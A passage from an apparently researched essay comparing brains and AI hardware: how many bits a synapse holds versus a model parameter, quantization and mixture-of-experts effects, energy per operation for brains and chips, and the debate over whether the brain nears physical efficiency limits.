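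The usual figure of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015). Many synapses sit on spines, small knobs on a dendrite, and spines with larger heads usually have stronger synapses. Bartol and colleagues used an electron microscope to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which contained 287 complete spines.

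Sometimes one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes, and the receiving cell has responded in the same way. If experience sets the size of a synapse, the two should match, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is. In 17 such pairs, including seven from two other rats, the spine heads were nearly identical in size. The typical spread within a pair (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.083, compared with 0.39 when the two synapses were on different dendrites.

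The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. To find how many sizes fit into that range, Bartol and colleagues gave each size a bell curve with a spread of 0.083 and spaced the curves so that an observer would assign a spine to the right one 69% of the time:

number of sizes = log 60 ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) = 26.3

bits = log2 26.3 = 4.7

The 1.015 is the number of standard deviations on each side of the mean that covers 69% of a bell curve. Raising the threshold to 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

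Some writers mistake the number of bits a synapse holds for the number of distinguishable sizes it can have. Sharma (2026), for example, writes in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that a synapse has "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states", but a synapse with that many states would hold only 2.2 bits.

*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same block. It sorted all the spines into non-overlapping bins and found 24 sizes, which would correspond to 4.59 bits if every size were equally common. Some sizes are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1 bits.

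The two results agree partly by luck. Samavat and colleagues used only the ten pairs from the original block, whose typical spread was 0.12. That spread alone would lower the 2015 formula's count to 19 sizes. But they also used the full range of spines, which covers a factor of 163 instead of 60, and this raises the count again. The older method is sensitive to such changes. Adding one unusually large spine from an earlier study raises its count to 39, while the new method's count rises only from 24 to 25. The difference in bits is small, because even 39 sizes correspond to only 5.3 bits.

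*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, a study of mouse visual cortex, suggests a much lower figure. It models a synapse's size as the sum of a part with only two possible values and a part that varies continuously. When two synapses connected the same two neurons, their two-valued parts tended to match, but their continuous parts did not. If the continuous part is mostly random drift, a possibility raised in the paper, these synapses hold at most one bit each. However, the continuous part may still store information, because two synapses between the same neurons can be on different dendritic branches, where local activity differs.

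Whatever a synapse stores, a single spike reveals little of it, because synapses often fail to release their chemicals. If a synapse releases them with probability p, averaging out the randomness to a spread of 0.083 takes

n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.083²)

spikes. For p = 0.2 that is 581 spikes, or about 14 minutes at 0.7 spikes per second. Bartol and colleagues conclude that a synapse must average its activity over minutes to set its size so precisely.

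### From one synapse to a brain

Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of 59 to 590 terabytes for the whole brain comes from multiplying 4.7 bits per synapse by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. It applies a measurement from a small sample of rat hippocampus to every synapse in the human brain, and the result depends a good deal on the assumptions.

| What each synapse stores | Bits | Storage with 10^14 synapses | Storage with 10^15 synapses |
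|---|---|---|---|
| One of 26 sizes | 4.7 | 59 TB | 590 TB |
| One of 24 sizes, some more common | 4.1 | 51 TB | 510 TB |
| One of two sizes | 1 | 12.5 TB | 125 TB |
| One of 26 sizes and one of 1,000 possible targets | 14.7 | 180 TB | 1,800 TB |

The last row adds the wiring, which the usual estimate leaves out. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a brain can store information by choosing where to grow a synapse as well as how strong to make it. A choice among t possible targets holds up to log2 t bits. If there were 1,000 targets, a number used here only as an example, the choice would hold up to 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's size holds.

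Writing down the wiring of an existing brain would take more storage. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes 36 bits, so a list of every synapse's target would fill 450 to 4,500 terabytes. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) also describes fuller versions that record the position and radius of the terminals on each side of the synapse. But such a list would mostly record where neurons happen to be rather than what the brain has learned. It could also be much shorter if many connections are local.

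The estimate leaves out some properties of synapses. One is the probability that a synapse releases neurotransmitter, which tends to rise with the synapse's size and so adds information only where it varies independently of size. A synapse can also become temporarily stronger or weaker during a burst of spikes, and Samavat and colleagues mention slower biochemical states that could store more information.

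Redundancy between synapses suggests that 59 terabytes is too high. The two synapses in each pair behind the 4.7-bit figure, for example, are the same size, so together they hold 4.7 bits rather than 9.4. Such pairs were rare in the block, but other synapses may duplicate information in less obvious ways. However, a group of synapses could also hold more information than its members do separately. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* finds this effect, called synergy, in a simple mathematical model of memory.

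The larger problem with the 59-terabyte estimate is that it counts what someone could read with a microscope, whereas a brain has to retrieve its memories through spikes. Theorists therefore calculate how much a whole network can store and recall. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) does this for synapses with two strengths. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) study synapses with a limited number of strengths, in which new memories overwrite old ones. They find that these synapses store about as much as synapses with unlimited, continuous strengths, as long as the number of synapses per neuron stays below a limit that is roughly the number in real brains. Finer differences in synapse size may therefore add little to what a brain can remember.

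### Two bits of knowledge, or 3.6 bits of anything

Experimenters can control all of a language model's training data, so they can measure how much of it the model retrieves. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million made-up people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The wording and order of the sentences varied, so a model had to learn the facts rather than a fixed text.

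Because the facts are random, their information content is easy to calculate. There are 12 × 28 × 200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes 16 bits. A whole biography takes about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. From each model's accuracy, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and designs reached about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the biographies of about 3.7 million people.

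The models achieved this after seeing each fact 1,000 times. With only 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training data and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. They estimate that those sources total 20.5 billion words, so the claim is true only if the text contains fewer than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word on average. They believe it does but did not measure it.

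In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Because the tokens are random, the sequences contain no facts, language or other patterns to learn. Each token contains 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704. A model that has memorised a sequence predicts it well, and can therefore be used to compress it into fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount memorised.

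As the dataset grew, the amount the models memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences, or 3.65 bits per parameter. Models trained with 16-bit numbers averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and those trained with 32-bit numbers averaged 3.83, so doubling the memory increased capacity by only 9%. Morris and colleagues call their results lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

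Part of the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits may come from repetition. When the dataset was just large enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model, training repeated each sequence about 57,000 times. The tasks also differ, since reproducing a fixed string is easier than expressing a stored fact in new words.

Other experiments with random data give lower figures. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 100,000 strings of 100 random bits, some far more frequent than others. In the longer training runs, the rarest string would have appeared only about 40 times. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that had to memorise random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter. In all these experiments, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters,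 but the bits per parameter vary sevenfold across them.

The number of repetitions a model needs to memorise a string also varies. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer, and that models memorised faster with practice. When they replaced all the strings halfway through training, the models learned the new set faster than the first. The largest one-layer model memorised some new strings after seeing them once.

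*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from how many facts they know. These estimates may be inaccurate because repetition and useless text in the training data also affect how many facts a model stores.

### Fewer bits, fewer effective parameters

If a 16-bit parameter stores only 2 to 4 bits, rounding it to fewer bits should lose little information. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding a trained model's parameters to 8 bits lost no knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

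A model copes better if it trains with rounded weights from the start. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, describe what it still loses as a reduction in its number of parameters. A model with N weights of P bits each predicts text about as well as a full-precision model with

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

parameters. The constant γ describes how sensitive the model is to rounding, and their fit gives 2.67 for weights. Ignoring a small offset in the fit, a model keeps 95% of its effective parameters at 8 bits, 78% at 4 bits and 67% at 3. Four billion 4-bit weights take up as much memory as one billion 16-bit weights, but by this formula they are worth 3.1 billion.

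To speed up training, the chip also has to round the intermediate results, including those in the attention cache. The cache and the other intermediate results each add a similar factor to the formula. If everything is stored in P bits, the formula becomes roughly N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))^3, where γ is an average value. With fewer bits, each operation takes less computation but the model is less effective. Kumar and colleagues find that 7 to 8 bits is the best compromise, whatever the training budget. They fitted the formula to 465 training runs, mostly of small models, and warn that the constants depend on the model and the data.

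*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula from Kumar and colleagues, who worked mainly with integers, fits poorly for the low-precision floating-point numbers that AI chips mostly use. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) offers an explanation based on a much simpler kind of model. Rounding to integers adds errors of similar size to large and small values, which overwhelms the small ones and reduces the model's effective size. Floating-point errors are proportional to the value, so the model keeps its effective size. The training method also matters. *QuEST* (2025) uses an improved method, fits a separate multiplier for each precision, and finds that about 4 bits is best.

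The newest version comes from Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*:

L = (A × (ρ_N × N)^(−α) + B × (ρ_D × D)^(−β))^c + ε_f + ε_b + E

L is the model's error in predicting text, and D is the number of training tokens. ρ_N and ρ_D are the shares of the parameters and tokens that remain effective after rounding. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, and A, B, α, β and c are fitted constants. The new terms, ε_f and ε_b, are errors caused by rounding that persist however large the model or dataset becomes.

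Kim and colleagues explain the persistent error with a one-weight model. The ideal weight is 0.25, but the model rounds the weight to a whole number before using it. Training adjusts an unrounded copy, which rises while the rounded weight is 0 and falls three times as fast while it is 1. The copy hovers around 0.5, so the rounded weight keeps switching between 0 and 1 and is 1 a quarter of the time. The average squared error is 0.19, three times what it would be if the weight stayed at 0, and more training doesn't reduce it.

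In tests on models with up to 0.9 billion parameters, this formula predicted errors more accurately than the earlier ones. It also implies that the best precision rises with the training budget, which contradicts Kumar and colleagues. That makes sense if part of the error is fixed, because that part becomes a larger share of the total as the rest shrinks. If Kim and colleagues are right, no effective parameter count can fully describe a low-precision model, since extra parameters can't make up for the fixed error.

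### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts: the total and the number active for each token. In each layer, a small network called a router scores the experts for every token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. As *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the layer then adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight from the router. Mixtral 8×7B uses two of the eight experts in each layer. Its 12.9 billion active parameters are slightly more than a quarter of its total of 46.7 billion because every token also uses some shared parts. The two figures imply about 45.1 billion parameters in the experts and 1.6 billion in the shared parts.

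The arithmetic for each token depends on the number of active parameters, but memory use and the amount of knowledge a model can store depend on the total. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and these stored just 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models of the same total size. That is about 17 bits per active parameter, more than a 16-bit number can hold, so much of the knowledge must be in experts that are idle for any given token.

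*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) suggests that this extra storage may also protect mixture-of-experts models when engineers round their weights to very few bits. That remains a guess, since Allen-Zhu and Li didn't round the weights of any such models.

The gap between total and active synapses in a brain is wider still. At 0.7 spikes per second, only 0.7% of synapses receive a spike in any hundredth of a second. For storage, the total number of synapses is therefore best compared with a model's total parameters.

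### Memory per unit of processing rate

Dividing a system's memory by its processing rate shows how much it stores for each operation per second. The table uses peak rates for the chips, at 8-bit precision for the two NVIDIA chips.

| System | Memory | Operations per second | Bytes per operation per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain with 10^14 synapses | 59 TB | 7 × 10^13 | 0.84 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 2.0 × 10^15 | 4.0 × 10^-5 |
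| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 GB | 1.75 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^-5 |
| Groq (on-chip memory only) | 0.23 GB | 1.9 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^-6 |
| Cerebras CS-3 (on-chip memory only) | 44 GB | 1.25 × 10^17 | 3.5 × 10^-7 |

The H100's figure doubles to 8 × 10^-5 at 16 bits because its peak rate halves. Relative to speed, the brain has about 20,000 times as much memory as an H100 at 8 bits and about 2 million times as much as a CS-3. Rubin has less memory for its speed than the older H100.

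The brain's figure is 0.59 bytes per synapse divided by 0.7 spikes per second. The number of synapses cancels out because it multiplies both the memory and the rate. The figure is so high mainly because the brain uses each synapse only once every 1.4 seconds, while an H100 at its peak could do a multiply-accumulate for every byte in its memory about every 80 microseconds.

The comparison uses the brain's average rate but the chips' peak rates. When an H100 generates text for a single user, bandwidth limits it to about 6.7 × 10^12 operations per second. Its figure is then 0.012 bytes, and the brain's is only 70 times higher. If neurons average 10 spikes per second, the brain's figure falls to 0.06 bytes, still well over a thousand times the H100's at peak. It falls to 1.3 × 10^-4 bytes, about three times the H100's at peak, only if each synapse also holds just 1 bit and each spike counts as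 100 FLOP.

### Can parameters and synapses be compared?

A synapse and a parameter both set the strength of one connection, and learning adjusts both. However, the estimates of 4.7 bits for a synapse and 2 to 3.6 bits for a parameter measure different things. The synapse estimate is based on how many values a synapse can take, so it should be compared with the 8 or 16 bits used to store a parameter. The parameter estimate is the amount of information that can be retrieved from a model per parameter, and nobody has measured the equivalent for a brain.

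Unlike a parameter, a synapse also acts unreliably and changes over several timescales, and Olin-Ammentorp calls it "reductive" to equate a synapse's work with one multiplication. A language model applies the same parameters to every token in a text, but a synapse stays where it is, so a brain needs two sets of synapses to do the same operation in two places. A brain might therefore need many more synapses than a model needs parameters to do the same job.

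Wright and colleagues nevertheless argue from synapse counts that human-level intelligence may need 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21, though they say they don't know whether it will. Today's biggest models have about 10^12 parameters, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses and its neurons are much more complicated than artificial ones. A model with 10^18 parameters of 8 bits each would take up an exabyte, and a Rubin GPU would need more than half a day to read it once.

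The storage estimates give some support to the lower figure. If the brain holds 59 to 590 terabytes of retrievable information, a model that stores 2 bits per parameter would need 2 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^15 parameters to hold as much.

The higher figures depend on how complicated each neuron is. The seven-layer network that Beniaguev, Segev and London fitted to a simulated neuron has about 9 million parameters, so 10^11 copies would have about 10^18. But most of those parameters describe how one type of cell works, so a brain model could reuse them for other cells of that type. The newer ELM model uses only a few thousand parameters per neuron, which would bring the total down to around 5 × 10^14 even without reuse.

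The argument also relies on the assumption that a machine needs as many adjustable parts as a brain to do the same things. But a different design may need far fewer, as in Carlsmith's comparison with bridges. Language models already match or exceed people at some tasks with at most a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

People may also learn much less than their synapses could hold. Olin-Ammentorp cites a rate of about 10 bits per second for human activities such as speaking, solving a Rubik's cube and playing video games. At that rate, a person who never slept would produce 2.5 × 10^10 bits in 80 years, or about 3 gigabytes. A model with 13 billion parameters could store that much at 2 bits per parameter. This estimate doesn't show that 13 billion parameters are enough, because it leaves out everything a person knows but never expresses, and the senses take in far more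 than 10 bits per second. But it suggests that the synapse count is weak evidence that AI needs 10^15 parameters, and even weaker evidence that it needs 10^18 or 10^21.

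## How much energy does one operation take in a brain and in a chip?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 can draw 700. People often take this as proof that brains compute more efficiently. But a watt is a joule per second, so comparing watts leaves out how much each system does in that second. Olin-Ammentorp fixes this by dividing the brain's power by its synaptic operations per second:

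energy per operation = power ÷ (synapses × spikes per synapse per second)

If a brain has 10^14 synapses and its neurons fire 0.7 times per second, one operation takes 286 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). With 10^15 synapses, it takes 29 femtojoules. These figures correspond to 3.5 and 35 trillion operations per joule, or 3.5 and 35 TOPS/W, the unit used to rate chips.

Of the three inputs, only the power is well measured, and it stays at 20 watts whatever we assume about the other two. A higher guess for the firing rate therefore makes the brain look more efficient:

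| Mean firing rate | 10^14 synapses | 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per second | 2,000 fJ (0.5 TOPS/W) | 200 fJ (5 TOPS/W) |
| 0.7 per second | 286 fJ (3.5 TOPS/W) | 29 fJ (35 TOPS/W) |
| 10 per second | 20 fJ (50 TOPS/W) | 2 fJ (500 TOPS/W) |

Raising the estimate of the brain's firing rate tenfold lowers the estimated energy per operation tenfold. But a brain that actually fired ten times as often would need more power, because spikes use energy.

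The value in the bottom right corner of the table is probably impossible, because it would require 100 watts if each spike used 10 femtojoules at each synapse, which is Zhou and colleagues' figure.

Glucose measurements give another check. According to *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), the primate cortex uses 5,000 to 9,000 glucose molecules per second for each synapse. Burning one molecule releases about 4.7 × 10^-18 joules, so each synapse accounts for 23 to 42 femtojoules per second. At 0.7 spikes per second, that is 33 to 60 femtojoules per spike, near the low end of Olin-Ammentorp's range. This calculation also relies on an assumed firing rate, so it can't check that assumption.

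### Chips on the same scale

The next table compares chips with the brain. NVIDIA's site of 40,000 Rubin GPUs draws 100 megawatts, so each GPU's share is 2,500 watts. The power figures for the other chips come from Katti and colleagues. The H100's rate is for dense matrices. The table gives maximum rates for the chips and an average rate for the brain.

| System | What counts as an operation | What the power covers | Energy per operation (fJ) | TOPS/W |
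|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 10^14 synapses | One spike at one synapse | Whole brain | 286 | 3.5 |
| Brain, 10^15 synapses | One spike at one synapse | Whole brain | 29 | 35 |
| H100 | 8-bit FLOP | GPU and its memory | 354 | 2.8 |
| Rubin | 8-bit FLOP | Share of a whole site | 143 | 7 |
| Rubin | 4-bit FLOP | Share of a whole site | 71 | 14 |
| HERMES, one-step reads | Analog multiplication or addition | Chip | 102 | 9.8 |
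| HERMES, four-step reads | The same, more precise | Chip | 403 | 2.5 |
| Loihi 2 | Operation, precision not given | Chip | 67 | 15 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Operation, precision not given | Chip | 156 | 6.4 |
| TrueNorth | One spike at one synapse | Chip | 2,500 | 0.4 |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Operation, precision not given | Chip | 108,000 | 0.009 |

SpiNNaker2 is a digital spiking chip, and BrainScaleS-2 is a research chip from Heidelberg University with analog neurons.

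In a survey of 170 AI accelerators, Olin-Ammentorp found most below 3.5 TOPS/W, the low end for the brain, and expected the gap to close over the next decade. At its peak rate, Rubin is already within the brain's range, even counting the power used by the rest of the site. The two chips with the worst figures have quite brain-like designs. Their old manufacturing processes explain part of this, but evidently a chip can imitate neurons closely and still use a lot of energy per operation. TrueNorth's selling point was its total power draw of only 65 milliwatts.

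The comparison also depends on how operations are counted. A MAC counts as two operations, but a spike at a synapse counts as one. The brain's rating can stay as it is if a spike only adds a weight to a total, but it should double to between 7 and 70 TOPS/W if a spike is equivalent to a whole MAC.

### What the power covers

Carlsmith cites loose estimates that 40% of the brain's 20 watts goes to tasks other than signalling. Excluding that share would lower the energy per synaptic operation to between 17 and 171 femtojoules.

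Chip figures tend to err the other way, often leaving out the host computer, the network and the cooling, and sometimes the memory. A GPU needs these just as a neuron needs its upkeep, so a fair comparison should include the support on both sides or exclude it on both.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* lists the whole Frontier supercomputer at 21 megawatts for 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is 12,500 femtojoules per operation, 44 to 440 times the brain's figure. But Frontier's rate is for 64-bit numbers, and a comparison with matching boundaries can still mislead if the precisions differ. NVIDIA's Rubin site would need 76,000 femtojoules for each 64-bit operation on its native circuits, about a thousand times its 4-bit figure.

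It is possible to redo the Rubin comparison with the whole site on one side, the whole brain on the other, and both doing real work. In the earlier example of a GPU whose memory is full of conversations, the chip generates at most 10,800 tokens per second, which takes 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second:

2,500 W ÷ (1.5 × 10^15 operations per second) = about 1,650 fJ per operation

This is 6 to 58 times the brain's figure. GPUs generating text often draw only about half their maximum power, and if the whole site's power fell in proportion, the ratio would be 3 to 29. So the brain comes out ahead at either end of its range, whereas on peak rates Rubin beat the brain's worse figure by a factor of two. (GPUs can still use less energy per word, since a brain may do many more operations for each one.)

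### Where the energy goes

In a brain, most of the energy seems to go into sending signals from one place to another. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) divided the cortex's energy use between computation and communication, which they took to include spikes and other signalling between cells. A preprint of the work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Both figures measure power supplied by ATP, the molecule cells make from glucose and use as fuel.

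The absolute numbers are uncertain. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), gave 0.2 watts for computation and more than 20 times as much for communication. Katti and colleagues cite the 2021 paper for about 0.05 watts for computation and 1.67 watts for communication. The estimates for computation therefore differ by a factor of four, but in every version communication uses at least 20 times as much energy as computation.

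If the neocortex has 164 trillion synapses, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, and each receives 0.7 spikes per second, then the 0.1 watts used for computation comes to 0.9 femtojoules per synaptic operation, and the 3.5 watts used for communication comes to 30 femtojoules. Quoting only the first figure would make the brain look more efficient than it is, just as counting the energy used by a chip's multipliers but not its wires would overstate the chip's efficiency.

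The split between communication and computation also depends on how computation is defined. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* finds that synapses use most of the cortex's energy, often around 90%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because synaptic energy could count as either communication or computation. A synapse is both the end of a communication line and the place where a weight acts on a signal.

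Chips also use far more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites typical figures of 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. That is 20 picojoules (20,000 femtojoules) per bit fetched.

This seems too high for a GPU with memory in the same package. It would mean that an H100 reading 3.35 terabytes per second spends 540 watts on memory alone, more than the 350 to 420 watts that H100s draw while generating text. Moving data still uses most of the energy, though. When serving a single user, an H100 does about 6.7 × 10^12 operations per second, so at 350 watts it uses 52 picojoules per operation, nearly 150 times the figure in the table.

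### Moving a brain's worth of weights

Jacob Cannell works out what this means for a network the size of a brain in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Suppose the network's weights take up 10^15 bits and sit in memory 3 centimetres from the processor. Cannell puts the energy lost in the wires at 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre. Moving every weight to the processor once then takes

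10^15 bits × 10^-19 J per bit per nm × 3 × 10^7 nm = 3,000 J

At 100 passes per second, moving the weights would take 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the power of a brain. A brain keeps its weights in the synapses and moves only the neurons' signals. Each neuron has about 10,000 synapses, so there are 10,000 times fewer signals than weights, and carrying the signals over the same wires would take 30 watts.

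The 300-kilowatt figure may be too low, because it includes only the power used in the wires. At 20 picojoules per bit for a complete memory access, the total would be 2 megawatts.

However, the example assumes that the computer fetches every weight 100 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. If it fetched a weight only when its synapse received a spike, 0.7 times a second on average, the wires would use 2.1 kilowatts instead of 300. Shortening the distance between the memory and the arithmetic circuits from 3 centimetres to a tenth of a millimetre, as might be possible in a chip with memory beside every core, would alone reduce the 300 kilowatts to 1. With both changes, moving weights would take 7 watts. The 300 kilowatts therefore result from the machine's layout and the way it schedules its work, rather than from electronics as such.

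That machine would be hard to build, because at the CS-3's memory density, 10^15 bits would fill about 2,800 wafers, and the neurons' signals would have to travel between them. Batching would reduce the power needed per copy of the network without any new hardware. Running 1,000 copies together would bring Cannell's example to 300 watts per copy.

### The Landauer limit

Wires and transistors improve over the years, but physics sets a minimum for one kind of step, which is erasing a bit. Before the erasure, the memory might hold a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it is in a single known state, so it has lost some entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel describes temperature as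 the exchange rate between energy and entropy. The least heat per bit is

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. A brain with 20 watts can therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (3.0 × 10^-21) = about 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Some published versions round this up to 10^22.

The brain is far from this ceiling. It uses 29 to 286 femtojoules per synaptic operation, which is 10^7 to 10^8 times the Landauer energy for erasing one bit. Levy and Calvert found a similar factor, 10^8, by comparing the bits per joule of a neuron's computation with the physical ideal. An H100 at its 8-bit peak uses about 10^8 times the Landauer energy per operation, so brains and chips are roughly equally far from the ceiling.

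But one operation may involve many erasures. Carlsmith notes that an ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one, so an 8-bit FLOP erases at least 8 bits. The intermediate steps erase additional bits. The best current designs for digital multipliers need about 8n² erasures to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 for 8-bit numbers. At that rate, the ceiling for 20 watts falls to 1.3 × 10^19 multiplications per second. If one spike at one synapse were equivalent to an 8-bit multiplication, the brain would use 20,000 to 200,000 times the minimum energy, instead of 10^7 to 10^8 times.

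Another argument gives a similar ceiling without using Landauer's limit. Each ATP molecule releases about 25 kT of energy, so a 20-watt brain can use around 2 × 10^20 molecules per second. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do anything as useful as a FLOP, which would limit it to 2 × 10^19 such operations per second.

In principle, a computer can also avoid erasing information by keeping enough of its inputs to undo every step, and the limit doesn't apply to those steps. Riedel mentions a method from 1989 that converts any program to this reversible form but makes it run two or three times slower. It isn't worth doing on today's hardware, which loses thousands of kT per operation for other reasons. People disagree about whether it ever will be. David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*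 (2020), reports that statistical physicists now consider reversible computing not viable.

### Is the brain close to the practical limit?

Cannell argues that the Landauer limit is the wrong standard for the brain's efficiency, and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the efficiency a realistic machine of its size could achieve. If the brain is close to the practical limit, chips that match its efficiency will have little room left to improve, and Cannell concludes that AI would then pull away from human abilities more slowly.

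Cannell says a switch operating at the bare Landauer energy, about 0.02 electronvolts, gives the wrong answer half the time. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.) A reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt. Cannell treats a wire as a row of nanometre-long tiles, each using this minimum energy to pass a bit to the next, and calculates that the brain's wiring needs 0.1 to 1 watt.

The synapses account for the rest of the minimum energy. Cannell assumes that the more precise synapses work to about 8 bits, which takes around 100,000 charged particles per operation at 0.1 electronvolts each, for a total of 1.6 femtojoules. At 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second, that adds another 0.1 to 1 watt or so. Cannell assumes the brain uses 10 watts, which would be five to fifty times the minimum.

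Critics disputed nearly every step. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, points out that a reliable bit has to contain a lot of energy, but a device could recover most of it when erasing the bit and would have to lose only kT ln 2. DaemonicSigil also objects to the energy estimate for a synapse, because nothing in physics requires a machine to multiply with analog signals. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is, by DaemonicSigil's calculation, less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 20,000 times below the reply's estimate of Cannell's analog figure.

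Moving a bit also requires no minimum energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replied that the claim was only ever about conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed to state this more carefully.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes argues that conventional wires are not near their limit. He attributes the losses to chips using the same voltage for wires as for transistors. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a readable signal down a wire. The energy lost in charging a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about 500,000 times more energy than necessary.

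Engineers could in principle put a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor or find a switch that works at lower voltages. Byrnes lists several laboratory approaches and doesn't expect any of them to reach commercial chips soon.

The clearest counterexample to Cannell's argument came from a prize contest held to check it. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces a calculation for a 100-metre coaxial cable that carries a 1-watt signal. The cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry 160 billion bits per second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well below Cannell's lower bound of 10. The organiser had been sympathetic to Cannell and had given a talk on the idea, but became much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

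A thick cable wouldn't fit on a chip, and real chips lose roughly as much energy as Cannell's formula predicts. Byrnes gets similar losses from ordinary circuit theory, assuming engineers keep using the same voltage for wires and transistors. So the formula may describe current chips well but still be wrong about what is possible. Cannell's claim is most defensible in the mild form given in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, that the brain makes reasonably good trade-offs for a practical 10-watt computer.

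Other estimates of the practical limit are no more certain. Katti and colleagues put the minimum for conventional chips at about 100 femtojoules per operation. At its 4-bit peak, Rubin already uses only 71 femtojoules, even including a share of the site's power. Its figure would be above 100 if each multiply-accumulate counted as one operation instead of two.

### Cheap operations that do little

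A brain might use very little energy per operation but do far more operations than its tasks require. Carlsmith gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head, which takes a great many spikes but is equivalent to one FLOP. If it took five minutes, the brain would use 6,000 joules. Frontier would use about 10^-11 joules for the same multiplication, including a share of the machine's overheads.

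This is an unfair test, since evolution didn't select brains for long multiplication. Cannell concedes the point for arithmetic but thinks the brain does well at older tasks such as vision. People can recognise a complicated scene in 100 milliseconds to a second, and each step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition must take roughly 10 to 100 steps in a row. This is good evidence that the brain's circuits need few sequential steps, but much weaker evidence about their energy use, because a circuit could take few steps and still use many more neurons than necessary in each.

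### Slow operation

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and a chip's clock ticks about a million times faster. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine would need 10 kilowatts to run at a megahertz and 10 megawatts to run at a gigahertz. In that calculation, power and operations per second both rise in proportion to speed, so the energy per operation doesn't change.

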